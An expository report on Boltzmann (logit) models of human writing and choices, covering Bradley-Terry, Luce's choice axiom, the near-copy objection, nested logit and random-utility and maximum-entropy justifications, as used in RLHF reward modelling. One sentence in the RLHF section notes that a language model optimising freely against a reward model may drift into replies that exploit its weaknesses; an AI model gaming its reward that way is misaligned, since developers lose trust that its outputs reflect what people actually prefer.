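# Boltzmann models of human text and choices: the implicit reward they assume and when the assumption is justified

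## What a Boltzmann model of text or choices says

A Boltzmann model is a formula for the probability that a person will write a particular text or pick a particular option. It assumes that each option has a reward, a hidden score for how good the person considers it. Options with higher reward are exponentially more likely, but no option is certain or impossible. Psychologists, economists and AI researchers often record what people did and then look for the reward that makes that behaviour most probable. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a chatbot on people's judgements of its answers, depends on this inference. The model is named after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, whose distribution gives the probability that a system is in a state of a given energy.

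### The formula and an example

In symbols, the model is

p(y|x) = exp(λ r(x,y)) / Z(x).

Here x is the context, such as a question, and y is one possible response to it. r(x,y) is the reward of y in that context, which researchers call implicit because nobody observes it. The rationality parameter λ, which is zero or positive, sets how strongly reward affects behaviour. Z(x) is the sum of exp(λ r(x,y′)) over every option y′ on the menu, the set from which the person chooses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Raising an option's reward by one unit multiplies its odds against any other option by e^λ, whatever its starting reward.

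Suppose three replies to the same question have rewards 2, 1 and 0. At λ = 1, the exponentials of the rewards are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At λ = 2, the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so the reply with the highest reward is chosen more often.

| Reply | Reward | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
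| A | 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.993 |
| B | 1 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.007 |
| C | 0 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.00005 |

When λ is zero, the person picks at random, and as λ grows without limit, all the probability moves to the best option. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) uses these two extremes to explain the parameter. Rationality here means only consistency with r, so a person with bad taste who chooses consistently has a high λ. The only mistakes the formula can represent are random ones that become rarer as the gap in reward widens, so no value of λ fits someone who reliably chooses the option with the lower reward.

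When the menu has just two options, a and b, dividing top and bottom by exp(λ r(a)) gives

p(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(r(a) − r(b)))) = σ(λ(r(a) − r(b))),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. This is the Bradley-Terry model. With only replies A and B on offer, a person picks A 73% of the time at λ = 1 and 88% of the time at λ = 2.

### Where the model came from

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the two-option formula in 1928 in work on chess, and the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, after whom it is named, rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023). In its classical form, each item has a positive strength and wins with probability equal to its strength divided by the sum of the two. Setting the strength to exp(λ r) gives the version above. In 1959 the psychologist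 Duncan Luce extended the formula to menus of any size with his choice axiom, under which the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on the menu.

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a person's behaviour, rather than from comparisons between known alternatives, and infers the reward that the person seems to be pursuing. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) did this for 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using GPS traces of more than 100,000 miles of driving. The model gave each whole route a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, which was a weighted sum of features such as road type, speed and turns. On trips held out from the fitting, the model's most probable route matched the driver's for 79% of the distance on average, compared with 72% when assuming that drivers take the fastest route. The improvement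 is modest, but a route is a fairly close analogue of a text because both are a long series of small steps with one score for the whole.

RLHF descends more directly from preference-based reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a task from people's comparisons of its behaviour, so no engineer has to define a score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces this approach to two groups working independently in 2011. Paul Christiano and colleagues used it to train agents to play Atari games in 2017, and by 2019 researchers were applying it to text. According to Lambert, Gilbert and Zick in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), the first such work on large language models had people choose among four continuations, and later projects moved to pairs. They also remark that the RLHF literature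 seldom mentions inverse reinforcement learning, although the two problems are closely related.

### Language models and RLHF

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it gives a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities the model gives to the tokens in it. Developers train the model by next-token prediction, adjusting the network so that it gives higher probabilities to the tokens people wrote in a very large collection of text.

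RLHF comes after that and has three stages, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains for statisticians. Developers first fine-tune the model on replies that people wrote as good examples. Next they show annotators pairs of model-generated replies and record which one each annotator prefers. In one pair from a public dataset, two models were asked who the South African president is. One answered Jacob Zuma, and the annotator preferred the other's answer, Cyril Ramaphosa with a note that this might have changed. The developers fit a reward model, a network that scores each reply, to these records by maximising the average of log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). This is the Bradley-Terry model with λ set to 1. Finally they use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to make the language model produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

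The last stage includes a brake. A reward model is imperfect, and a language model that optimises against it freely may drift into replies that exploit its weaknesses. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for departing from the reference model π_ref, usually the model as it stood after the first stage. They measure the departure by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),

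where π is the model in training. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and it becomes large when π puts weight on replies that π_ref almost never gives. It is not symmetric. For the three replies above, going from the λ = 1 column to the λ = 2 column costs about 0.12, while the reverse costs 0.16. The full objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β is the KL coefficient.

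RLHF is now one of several training methods used after pretraining. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it alongside instruction fine-tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning for tasks with verifiable answers, such as mathematics and code. RLHF is still the main method for training on human preferences, which is where the Boltzmann assumption is used.

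### What people write and what they choose

The first stage of RLHF uses text that people wrote, and the second uses replies that people picked. A Boltzmann model can describe either with the same formula, but the options people choose from are very different in the two cases.

An annotator comparing two replies chooses between two options, both known to the researcher. A person writing a reply can in principle choose any string, so Z(x) is a sum over every possible string. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are around 10^94 strings of exactly twenty tokens. If length is unlimited, the sum is finite only when the exponentials shrink fast enough to outweigh the growing number of strings. At λ = 0 the model is then undefined, because no uniform distribution exists over infinitely many strings.

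Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that the formula can describe many kinds of behavior if the researcher is free to specify the menu. Someone who switches a robot off, for example, has chosen "off" over leaving it alone. They call a menu explicit when the person sees it, as in a comparison, and implicit when the researcher has to suppose it, as with a demonstration. With an implicit menu, one demonstration is weighed against every alternative the person could have produced, so it can rule out more candidate rewards than one comparison does. Jeon and colleagues also call an implicit menu "risky", because nobody observes it and the researcher may get it wrong. Ziebart and colleagues also had to choose a menu in the taxi study, and they fitted their model against a smaller class of reasonably good routes, largely because this was much faster than using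 all possible routes.

If a model's menu includes options the person never had, the model counts them as options the person turned down. Suppose someone loves good jokes but cannot write them. Good jokes hardly ever appear in her replies, so a model of her writing with all strings on the menu has to give them a low reward. When she is offered a good joke and a dull answer, she picks the joke, so a model of her choices gives it a high reward. Liu and colleagues explain that RLHF collects comparisons because people often find it much easier to compare two replies than to write an ideal one. Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

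For text, this report takes y to be a whole reply. Applying an exponential formula at each step instead can give different probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes, two of which share their first road. If the formula is applied to whole routes, each has probability one third. If the driver instead chooses turn by turn, weighing each turn by the best route that follows it, the route that branches off alone gets one half and the other two get a quarter each. Language models generate text one token at a time, so anyone who derives a reward from their probabilities has to keep track of whether the formula applies to whole replies or to single tokens.

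Researchers often apply claims about choices to text, or the reverse, without saying so. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) takes an estimation problem from the theory of random choice and applies it directly to written demonstrations. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), reports a proof that any language model trained by next-token prediction already contains a general-purpose reward model. The proof assumes that the training text consists of near-optimal expert demonstrations, which is a strong assumption for text collected from the web. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove something similar for fine-tuning on demonstrations, where the assumption is easier to accept because people wrote the examples to be good. Further training on the recovered reward improved their models on instruction-following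 benchmarks. This is decent evidence that the reward carries useful information, but it does not establish that the people who wrote the demonstrations would use the same reward to choose between two replies.

A model of choices can also be mistaken for a model of text. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) consider annotators whose choices follow Luce's axiom. The odds that such an annotator picks one reply over another equal the ratio of the two replies' probabilities under some distribution p*, the implicit preference distribution. They point out that an estimate of p* could be used directly as a language model. This is a coherent way to build a chatbot, but p* summarizes the annotator's choices and need not match the probabilities with which the annotator writes replies.

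These moves can be valid, but each assumes that a single reward governs both what people write and what they pick, which the formula does not establish. A Boltzmann model can fit the same person's writing and choices with two different rewards, in which case a theorem about one does not apply to the other.

### Two meanings of β

Papers in this area use the letter β for two quantities that have opposite effects. Jeon and colleagues use it for the human rationality parameter, as do Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. Dumoulin and colleagues use it for the KL coefficient, which Liu and colleagues write as τ. Papers often omit the symbol for rationality, which implicitly sets it to 1. Statisticians sometimes write λ_i for an item's log-strength, which RLHF researchers would call its reward.

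Confusing the two can cause large errors, because human rationality multiplies the reward and the KL coefficient divides it. The best policy under the RLHF objective is proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β). If β = 0.1 is a person's rationality, they choose among the three replies in the table almost at random, with probabilities of 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. If it is the KL coefficient, and the reference model gives each reply a probability of one third, the trained model produces reply A more than 99.99% of the time. In this report, λ means human rationality and β means the KL coefficient, whatever letters the original papers use.

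## Working out what the assumption commits one to

The Boltzmann formula allows a separate reward for every option, so on a single menu it can fit anything a person does. Take any distribution p that gives every option in context x a positive probability. Choose any λ above zero and any constant c, and set

r(x,y) = (1/λ) log p(y|x) + c.

Then exp(λ r(x,y)) = e^(λc) p(y|x). These terms sum to e^(λc) over the menu, because the probabilities sum to one, and dividing each term by that sum gives back p(y|x).

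Suppose an annotator rolls a die to choose among three replies. She takes A on a one, two or three, B on a four or five, and C on a six. With λ = 1 and c = 0, rewards of −0.69, −1.10 and −1.79 reproduce her choice probabilities, even though she has not read the replies. Halving the rewards and doubling λ fits equally well, so we cannot distinguish how much she cares from how consistently she chooses using a single menu. The formula rules out only a probability of exactly zero, and no finite sample can establish that a probability is zero.

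To get a prediction, or any other claim about the person, a researcher has to add something. There are four common additions, and a proof may rely on any of them:

- An option's reward stays the same when the rest of the menu changes.
- Rewards in different contexts or tasks have something in common. As written, r(x,y) can be an entirely different function for each x. Ziebart and colleagues used the same feature weights for every taxi trip, which is why they could fit some trips and predict others.
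- λ stays the same. If it can vary freely, the researcher can put a surprising choice down to a careless moment.
- The reward measures what people value. Choice data cannot establish this. An annotator who leans towards the longer reply, more strongly the longer it is, can pass every test described below with a reward proportional to length, and it remains an open question whether she values length or is just skimming.

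### Luce's choice axiom

The first addition is equivalent to Luce's choice axiom, provided λ is also stable. Hold the context fixed, and write P(a, M) for the probability that a person picks a from menu M. The axiom, in the form most useful here, requires that for any two menus M and N that both contain a and b,

P(a, M) / P(b, M) = P(a, N) / P(b, N).

Every Boltzmann model with one r and one λ satisfies this equality of ratios. On each side, the two probabilities have the same denominator Z, which cancels and leaves exp(λ(r(a) − r(b))).

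The converse takes only a few more lines. Assume the axiom and positive probabilities, let T be the menu of all options, and define r(a) = (1/λ) log P(a, T). For any smaller menu M containing a and b, the axiom gives

P(b, M) = P(a, M) · P(b, T) / P(a, T).

Summing over every b in M makes the left side 1, so

P(a, M) = P(a, T) / Σ_{b∈M} P(b, T) = exp(λ r(a)) / Σ_{b∈M} exp(λ r(b)).

This is the Boltzmann form. The reward is constructed the same way as for the die-roller, but the axiom also requires that a reward inferred from one menu predict choices on all the others. Once λ is fixed, r is unique up to an added constant.

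The proof uses choices from the full menu, which researchers seldom have. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) gives the exact condition for any collection of menus. It concerns cycles of options in which each option shares an observed menu with the next. Each shared menu gives two probabilities, that of picking the current option and that of picking the next one. A Boltzmann model fits the data if and only if, around every cycle, the product of the "current" probabilities equals the product of the "next" ones. The proof builds the reward by multiplying odds along a path from a reference option, and the cycle condition guarantees that every path to the same option gives the same answer.

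This condition can catch failures that simpler checks miss. Suppose a researcher has data on the menus {a, b, c}, {a, d}, {b, d} and {c, d}. No two of these menus share two options, so the data can't test Luce's axiom as stated above. But if people choose a from {a, d} more often than they choose b from {b, d}, yet choose b more often than a from {a, b, c}, no single reward can account for both results.

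When no cycles link different menus, the model is as untestable as it was on one menu. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm point to "star" designs, common in experimental economics and psychology, in which every option is compared only with one reference option. An evaluation that compares each new reply with the same baseline reply is a star design. Each reply's score is its log-odds against the baseline, and these scores will fit perfectly whether or not people choose as the model assumes. Also comparing two of the other replies with each other would make the model testable.

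The same analysis shows that the rewards of two options are comparable only if a chain of overlapping menus connects them. Replies to different prompts never appear on the same menu in ordinary preference data, so adding 5 to the reward of every reply to one prompt changes no choice probability. If a reward model gives 3 to an answer about tax and 1 to a poem, the comparisons provide no evidence that people preferred the tax answer. Any meaning in that difference has to come from assumptions about how the network generalises.

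### Odds along a chain of comparisons

For menus of two, the cycle condition becomes a rule about odds. Write O(a,b) for the odds that a beats b, which under the Boltzmann model are exp(λ(r(a) − r(b))). Then

O(a,c) = O(a,b) × O(b,c).

If a beats b with probability 0.7 and b beats c with probability 0.7, the odds are 7/3 in each case. Under the model these odds multiply to 49/9, so a must beat c with probability 49/58, or about 0.84. If c also beats a fourth option d with probability 0.7, a must beat d with probability of about 0.93. When a, b and c are offered together, the model predicts that they get 62%, 27% and 11% of the choices. If every pair has been observed, it is enough to check the multiplication rule on every set of three options, because longer cycles can be split into triangles. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), an analysis of votes on the chatbot leaderboard Chatbot Arena,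 calls this rule "the pairwise face of Luce's choice axiom".

Psychologists and economists also use weaker conditions, known as stochastic transitivity. If a beats b at least half the time and b beats c at least half the time, each condition sets a minimum for how often a beats c. The last column of the table gives each minimum when the first two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.8.

| Condition | Probability that a beats c | Example |
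|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least one half | 0.5 or more |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | at least the smaller of the two | 0.6 or more |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least the larger of the two | 0.8 or more |
| Boltzmann model | fixed by multiplying the odds | 0.857 exactly |

The Boltzmann model implies strong stochastic transitivity. If r(a) ≥ r(b) ≥ r(c), the reward gap between a and c is at least as large as the gap between a and b or between b and c. A larger gap makes the higher-reward option more likely to be chosen, so the probability of choosing a over c is at least as high as that of choosing a over b or b over c. The same argument applies to any model that gives each option a single score and makes the choice probability a fixed increasing function of the difference, logistic or not, so a failure of strong transitivity counts against all of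 these models.

A failure of weak transitivity is more serious. If most people pick a over b, b over c, and c over a, no reward fits these choices, even with a different positive λ for each pair. Conversely, if λ may differ from pair to pair, a Boltzmann model of pairwise choices assumes little more than a consistent ranking. Given such a ranking, one can assign rewards in that order and choose each λ to match the observed probability.

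The precise shape of the curve is hard to test. The psychologist Louis Thurstone's older model of comparisons uses a normal curve instead of the logistic, and in the table's example it predicts 0.863 rather than 0.857. Even a researcher who knew the other two probabilities exactly would need about 13,000 votes between a and c before that gap reached two standard errors. Chain tests are useful for finding larger failures, and similar options are a likely place to find them.

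### The near-copy objection

The economist Gérard Debreu raised the best-known objection to Luce's axiom in a 1960 review of Luce's book. Suppose an annotator choosing between two replies, A and B, picks each half the time. Now add A′, which is A with one word changed to a synonym. She is indifferent between A and A′, and would also pick A′ over B half the time. Under Luce's axiom, the odds between each pair stay even when all three are offered, so she must pick each reply a third of the time. Intuitively, A′ should take choices only from A, so she should pick B half the time and A and A′ a quarter of the time each.

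More copies make the problem worse. With nine versions of A on the menu, the axiom reduces B's share to one tenth, although neither B nor the annotator's opinion of it has changed. Later writers retold the objection with buses. A traveller torn between driving and taking a red bus should not become more likely to take a bus just because the company has painted half its buses blue.

The intuition depends on why the annotator hesitates. If she is unsure whether she wants what A and A′ both offer, she should treat them as one option, and B should keep its probability of one half. If she instead judges each reply separately, with an independent random error each time, the second copy gives the same content another chance to be overrated, and a probability of one third for each reply can be correct. The first account seems much more plausible for texts that differ by a synonym, since whatever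 she likes or dislikes in one is also in the other.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, argue that human preferences over text violate the axiom because almost any message has others that mean practically the same. They also show how near-copies can reverse the ranking in a fitted reward. Suppose 60% of people want one kind of reply and 40% want another, and the menu has two interchangeable replies of the popular kind and one of the other. The majority splits its choices evenly, so the shares are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. A Boltzmann model fitted to these shares gives the less popular kind of reply the highest reward, by a margin of log(4/3), or 0.29. The same model puts the popular kind ahead by 0.41 when it is fitted to a menu with one reply of each kind.

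They reproduced the effect with a real reward model and one question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-4 simulated the annotators and picked an answer written by GPT-4 over one written by GPT-3.5 about 70% of the time. After training on pairs with one answer from each model, the reward model chose the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. After training on menus with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, it did so less than half the time. Because the experiment used only one question and simulated annotators, it demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is. Standard reward fitting on pairs avoids this failure because a pair has no third reply to split the vote.

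Near-copies can still cause problems in pairwise comparisons, for a different reason. Let A⁺ be reply A with an obvious typo corrected. Nearly everyone, say 95%, picks A⁺ over A. If A and B are evenly matched, the chain condition requires A⁺ to beat B 95% of the time. But correcting a typo should hardly affect a choice between two quite different answers. A more believable figure, such as 57%, violates strong stochastic transitivity but satisfies the moderate version. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* reports this pattern among closely related chatbots. It offers the pattern only as a hypothesis for reward models, whose training data often includes both pairs sampled from one model and pairs from different models.

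Luce's axiom is also called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), but that name has a separate meaning in voting theory. There it requires that a group's ranking of two options depend only on how its members rank those two. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) found that RLHF violates the voting version in simulations. With two replies in the data, the trained model almost always gave the majority's favourite, but when a third was added, it switched to the other of the original two. A reward model can still satisfy Luce's axiom exactly in this case, because the axiom constrains choices under one fixed reward, and adding the third reply changed the data and therefore the fitted reward.

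### Nested logit and other ways to relax the axiom

Economists call the Boltzmann model of choice the multinomial logit, and their usual repair for near-copies is the nested logit. The researcher sorts the options into groups, or nests, of similar options. The model then treats a choice as two steps, first a nest and then an option within it. With λ set to 1, let S_i be the sum of exp(r(b)/μ) over the options b in nest i, where μ is a number above 0 and at most 1. Then

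P(nest i) = S_i^μ / Σ_j S_j^μ and P(a within nest i) = exp(r(a)/μ) / S_i.

The probability of choosing a is the probability of choosing its nest times the probability of choosing a within that nest. At μ = 1, the model reduces to the ordinary Boltzmann model. As μ approaches 0, a nest of equally good copies counts as a single option. For example, if A and A′ are in one nest and B is in another, all with reward 0, B's probability is 1/(1 + 2^μ), which is one third at μ = 1, 0.41 at μ = 0.5, and close to one half when μ is near 0. Luce's axiom still holds between options in the same nest.

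The nested model also accounts for the corrected typo. Within a nest, the formula divides the difference in reward by μ, so small differences between similar options have large effects. If A and B have a reward of 0, A⁺ has a reward of 0.3, and μ = 0.1, then A⁺ is chosen over A 95% of the time and over B 57% of the time, as in the example above.

Another approach is elimination by aspects, which the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1972. The chooser repeatedly selects a feature and discards the options that lack it, so options that share many features compete mostly with each other. A third approach averages several Boltzmann models, one for each type of person. The average need not satisfy Luce's axiom, even if each model does.

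These repairs require a description of which options are similar. *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) makes this criticism of elimination by aspects and related models, and proposes inferring similarity from a neural network's internal representations of the options. That may be practical for a short menu. For free text, a nested model would need all possible strings grouped by meaning, and a rule for how close two meanings must be to share a nest. Real similarity may also be a matter of degree. When *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) added a paraphrase of one option to the menu of an AI decision model, the competing option's share fell only from 0.656 to 0.640, where Luce's axiom predicts about 0.49. But the paraphrase and the original did not split their combined share evenly.

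### What text and comparisons can test

In a corpus of human writing, the menu in every context is the set of all strings, and nobody observes what the same people would write if some strings were removed. The fixed-menu result therefore applies, so the log-probabilities of whatever positive distribution the writers follow are a Boltzmann reward. The same is true for single tokens, because the menu at each position is the same vocabulary. Most long contexts also occur only once in a corpus, so a researcher cannot estimate the distribution without assuming that similar contexts lead to similar text.

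Testing Luce's axiom requires people who actually face a shorter list of replies. Renormalising a language model's probabilities over that list is not a test either, because the axiom prescribes renormalising and the result satisfies it automatically. One could ask some people to answer a question freely and others to answer it in under twenty words. If the axiom holds, the short answers should appear in the same proportions to one another in both groups. If they don't, a defender of the model could still reply that the word limit changed the context, and with it the reward r. The experiment therefore tests the axiom only together with the assumption that r stayed the same.

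Comparisons are more informative, but only if researchers collect them in the right pattern. A dataset with two replies per prompt has one menu per prompt and no cycles, so some reward fits any set of choice probabilities. If a reward model predicts such data badly, the cause may be the network or the assumption that prompts share some structure, rather than Luce's axiom. Testing the chain condition requires at least three replies to the same prompt, all three pairings, and repeated votes on each pair. With only one vote per pair, every observed frequency is zero or one, which gives no usable odds to multiply.

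The number of repeats also limits how small a violation can be detected. Suppose 100 annotators compare a with b and another 100 compare b with c, with 70% preferring the first reply each time. The predicted probability that a beats c is 0.84, but sampling error gives it a 95% interval of roughly 0.75 to 0.91. A few hundred votes can therefore reveal a large near-copy effect like the one with the typo, but not a modest departure from the rule. If the votes come from different people, the rule may also fail because they disagree with one another, even if each annotator follows it.

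## Choosing a reason to believe the model

Luce's axiom gives a condition for a Boltzmann reward to exist, but that reward is only a rescaled logarithm of a choice probability. To treat that number as an opinion or a value, a researcher needs an account of how people choose. Four accounts are in common use, and all lead to an exponential formula. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, takes this agreement between separate lines of argument as evidence that the form is important. The agreement is less helpful for interpreting r, because r means something different in each account.

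### Random utility

Suppose a person evaluates every option on the menu with some random error and picks the option with the highest evaluation. Economists call this a random utility model. Omitting the context x for brevity, we can write her evaluation of y as r(y) + ε(y)/λ, where the errors ε(y) are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, P(ε ≤ t) = exp(−e^(−t)). This distribution has a longer right tail, so large overestimates are more common than large underestimates. Its standard deviation is about 1.28, so the typical error is about 1.28/λ in units of reward.

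Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, gives a short proof, due to Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley, that these errors produce the Boltzmann formula. Define T(y) = exp(−λ r(y) − ε(y)), so that the option with the highest evaluation has the smallest T. The Gumbel formula implies that P(T(y) > t) = exp(−v(y) t), where v(y) = exp(λ r(y)). The T's therefore behave like waiting times in a race, and option a wins with probability

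P(a) = ∫₀^∞ v(a) e^(−v(a)t) Π_{b≠a} e^(−v(b)t) dt = v(a) / Σ_b v(b).

At λ = 1, one can picture the three replies with rewards 2, 1 and 0 as alarm clocks that ring at random, on average 7.39, 2.72 and 1 times an hour. Reply A's probability of 0.67 is the chance that its clock rings first.

On this account r is the person's average evaluation, up to a constant, and λ reflects how small her errors are. The claim depends heavily on the errors having a Gumbel distribution. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, reports that when errors are independent and identically distributed, only Gumbel errors (he calls them "Weibull") give Luce's form. Yellott shows that choices between two options are not enough to establish this, because only the difference between the two errors affects the choice, and several error distributions give the same logistic difference.

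One alternative to the Boltzmann model's Gumbel errors is their mirror image, in which large underestimates are more common than large overestimates. Carson, Sun and Sun (2024) show in *Random Utility Models with Skewed Random Components* that the two models give the same probabilities for pairs but diverge as the menu grows. For the three replies at λ = 1, Gumbel errors give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while mirrored errors give 0.70, 0.24 and 0.05. Because both models fit pairwise comparisons equally well, a dataset of pairs provides no reason to prefer the Boltzmann prediction for a menu of three.

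Normal errors lead to Thurstone's model instead. If each error has standard deviation s, the difference between two independent errors is normal with standard deviation s√2, and

P(a beats b) = Φ((r(a) − r(b)) / (s√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) presents random utility models as an alternative to Boltzmann rationality, which is true of this one but not of the Gumbel version. For larger menus Thurstone's probabilities have no convenient closed form, and McFadden mentions ease of computation among the attractions of the logit.

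The choice between the two curves matters most for pairs where annotators almost always pick the same reply. Suppose s is set so that both models give the better reply a 73% chance of being chosen when the reward gap is 1. If annotators then pick the worse reply of some pair once in a thousand comparisons, the inferred gap is 6.9 under the Boltzmann model and 5.0 under Thurstone's. Both models rank the two replies the same way, but a method that uses the size of r will give different results depending on which model was fitted.

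Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, write that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological justification for assuming that human errors follow a Gumbel distribution. The best argument is probably Yellott's. Someone choosing between coffee, tea and milk should pick coffee equally often if the menu instead has k identical cups of each. If every cup gets its own independent error, the chance of picking coffee depends on the largest of its k errors. For Gumbel errors, that maximum has the same distribution shifted up by log k. All three drinks get the same shift, so the choice probabilities stay the same. Yellott proves that, among models with independent, identically distributed errors, only the Gumbel has this property for every k. But the argument assumes that a person makes a separate error about each identical cup, and the same assumption makes near-copies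 a problem.

The result still holds when errors are correlated, as long as every pair of options has the same correlation. Yellott shows for normal errors that this amounts to adding one shared error to every evaluation, such as the effect of an annotator's generous mood, and a shared error cannot change which option comes first. The result fails when the correlations are unequal, which is one source of the near-copy problem. In McFadden's version, a taste for machines over animals raises the evaluation of every bicycle, so adding a second bicycle takes few choices from a pony.

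Correlation also affects choices between two options. If two normal errors each have variance s² and their correlation is ρ, their difference has variance 2s²(1 − ρ). A reward gap that gives a 57% preference when the errors are independent gives 96% when ρ is 0.99. The corrected-typo example roughly follows this pattern, so a researcher who assumed independent errors would greatly overestimate the value of fixing the typo.

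McFadden also points out that the "errors" need not be mistakes. One person who draws new evaluations for each choice is formally equivalent to a population with fixed but different tastes, each person choosing once. In the population case, r is an average over people and λ reflects how much they agree.

Random utility is hard to believe as an account of writing. The writer would have to evaluate every possible string, with an independent error for each. Among the 10^94 strings of twenty tokens, the largest Gumbel error would be about 216 at λ = 1. A sensible reply would need a much higher reward than gibberish to avoid losing to a string that the writer happened to overrate.

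### Maximum entropy

The maximum-entropy argument applies when an observer knows very little about how someone chooses. The entropy of a distribution, H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y), measures how spread out it is. Following the physicist Edwin Jaynes, the observer should pick the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit what she knows, because any other distribution would assume information she doesn't have.

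Suppose she knows the reward of every option and that the person obtains an average reward of m. Let b(y) = exp(λ r(y))/Z, with λ chosen so that b also has average reward m. For any distribution p with that average,

KL(p ‖ b) = −H(p) − λm + log Z.

Setting p = b makes the left side zero, so H(b) = log Z − λm. Substituting this back gives H(b) − H(p) = KL(p ‖ b), which is never negative and is zero only when p = b. The Boltzmann distribution therefore has the highest entropy.

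Jeon and colleagues apply this to satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough. They set the person's average reward equal to the best available reward minus a shortfall ε. Each shortfall corresponds to exactly one λ. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, a shortfall of 0.15 gives λ = 2, a shortfall of 0.42 gives λ = 1, and a shortfall of 1 gives λ = 0. A shortfall above 1 gives a negative λ, which describes someone who tends to pick the worse replies.

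Jeon and colleagues conclude that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent, but this is too strong if "satisficing" has Simon's meaning. Suppose a person accepts the first reply she sees with a reward of at least 1, and A and B are equally likely to come first. She picks each of them half the time and never picks C, for an average reward of 1.5. The Boltzmann distribution with that average has λ = 0.83 and gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.62, 0.27 and 0.12. This distribution is a reasonable guess for an observer who knows only the average reward, but it is wrong about all three replies. Maximum entropy justifies the observer's guess but does not describe how the person chooses.

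The argument also starts from a known r, whereas reward learning starts from behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues avoided this in the taxi study by constraining observable features instead of reward. If f_k(y) is the amount of feature k in option y, the observer requires the average of each f_k under her distribution to equal the average in the data. The highest-entropy distribution is then

p(y) ∝ exp(Σ_k θ_k f_k(y)),

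where the weights θ_k are whatever values satisfy the constraints. They are also the maximum-likelihood weights for this formula. The sum in the exponent takes the place of λr, so the reward is a by-product of matching the averages. The observer may say that this reward summarises the features she recorded with no further assumptions, but not that the writers valued those features.

Ziebart's later sequential version handles tasks in which random events occur between decisions. It adds up the entropy of each action given only what has happened so far, because a person cannot react to future events. When someone writes a reply without interruption, no random events occur between tokens, so this sum equals the entropy of the whole reply, and the sequential version gives the same distribution over replies as the earlier version. It can also express that distribution one token at a time through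 the soft Bellman equation. The two versions can differ in a conversation, where the other speaker's answers are uncertain.

Even the claim that the Boltzmann model assumes the least depends on how the observer counts the options. If she lists paraphrases separately, an answer becomes more probable just by having many of them, as it does under Luce's axiom. Jeon and colleagues' general definition measures entropy relative to a base measure, which gives each option a weight before reward is considered. Giving every string of text equal weight would be strange, since most strings are gibberish.

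### Costly information and the default distribution

A third account makes those starting weights part of the person. She has a default distribution q, which describes what she would do without thinking, and moving away from it takes effort. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun develop this idea in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012). If the cost is KL(p ‖ q)/λ, she chooses p to maximise

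Σ_y p(y) r(y) − (1/λ) KL(p ‖ q).

Let p̂(y) = q(y) exp(λ r(y)) / Z_q, where Z_q makes the probabilities add up to one. Expanding the logarithms turns the objective into (1/λ)(log Z_q − KL(p ‖ p̂)). Only the divergence depends on p, and it is smallest when p = p̂. The solution is therefore

p(y) ∝ q(y) exp(λ r(y)).

The optimal policy in RLHF has the same form, with the reference model in place of q. The ordinary Boltzmann model is the case where q is uniform. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes this as the case where the agent starts out indifferent between its actions.

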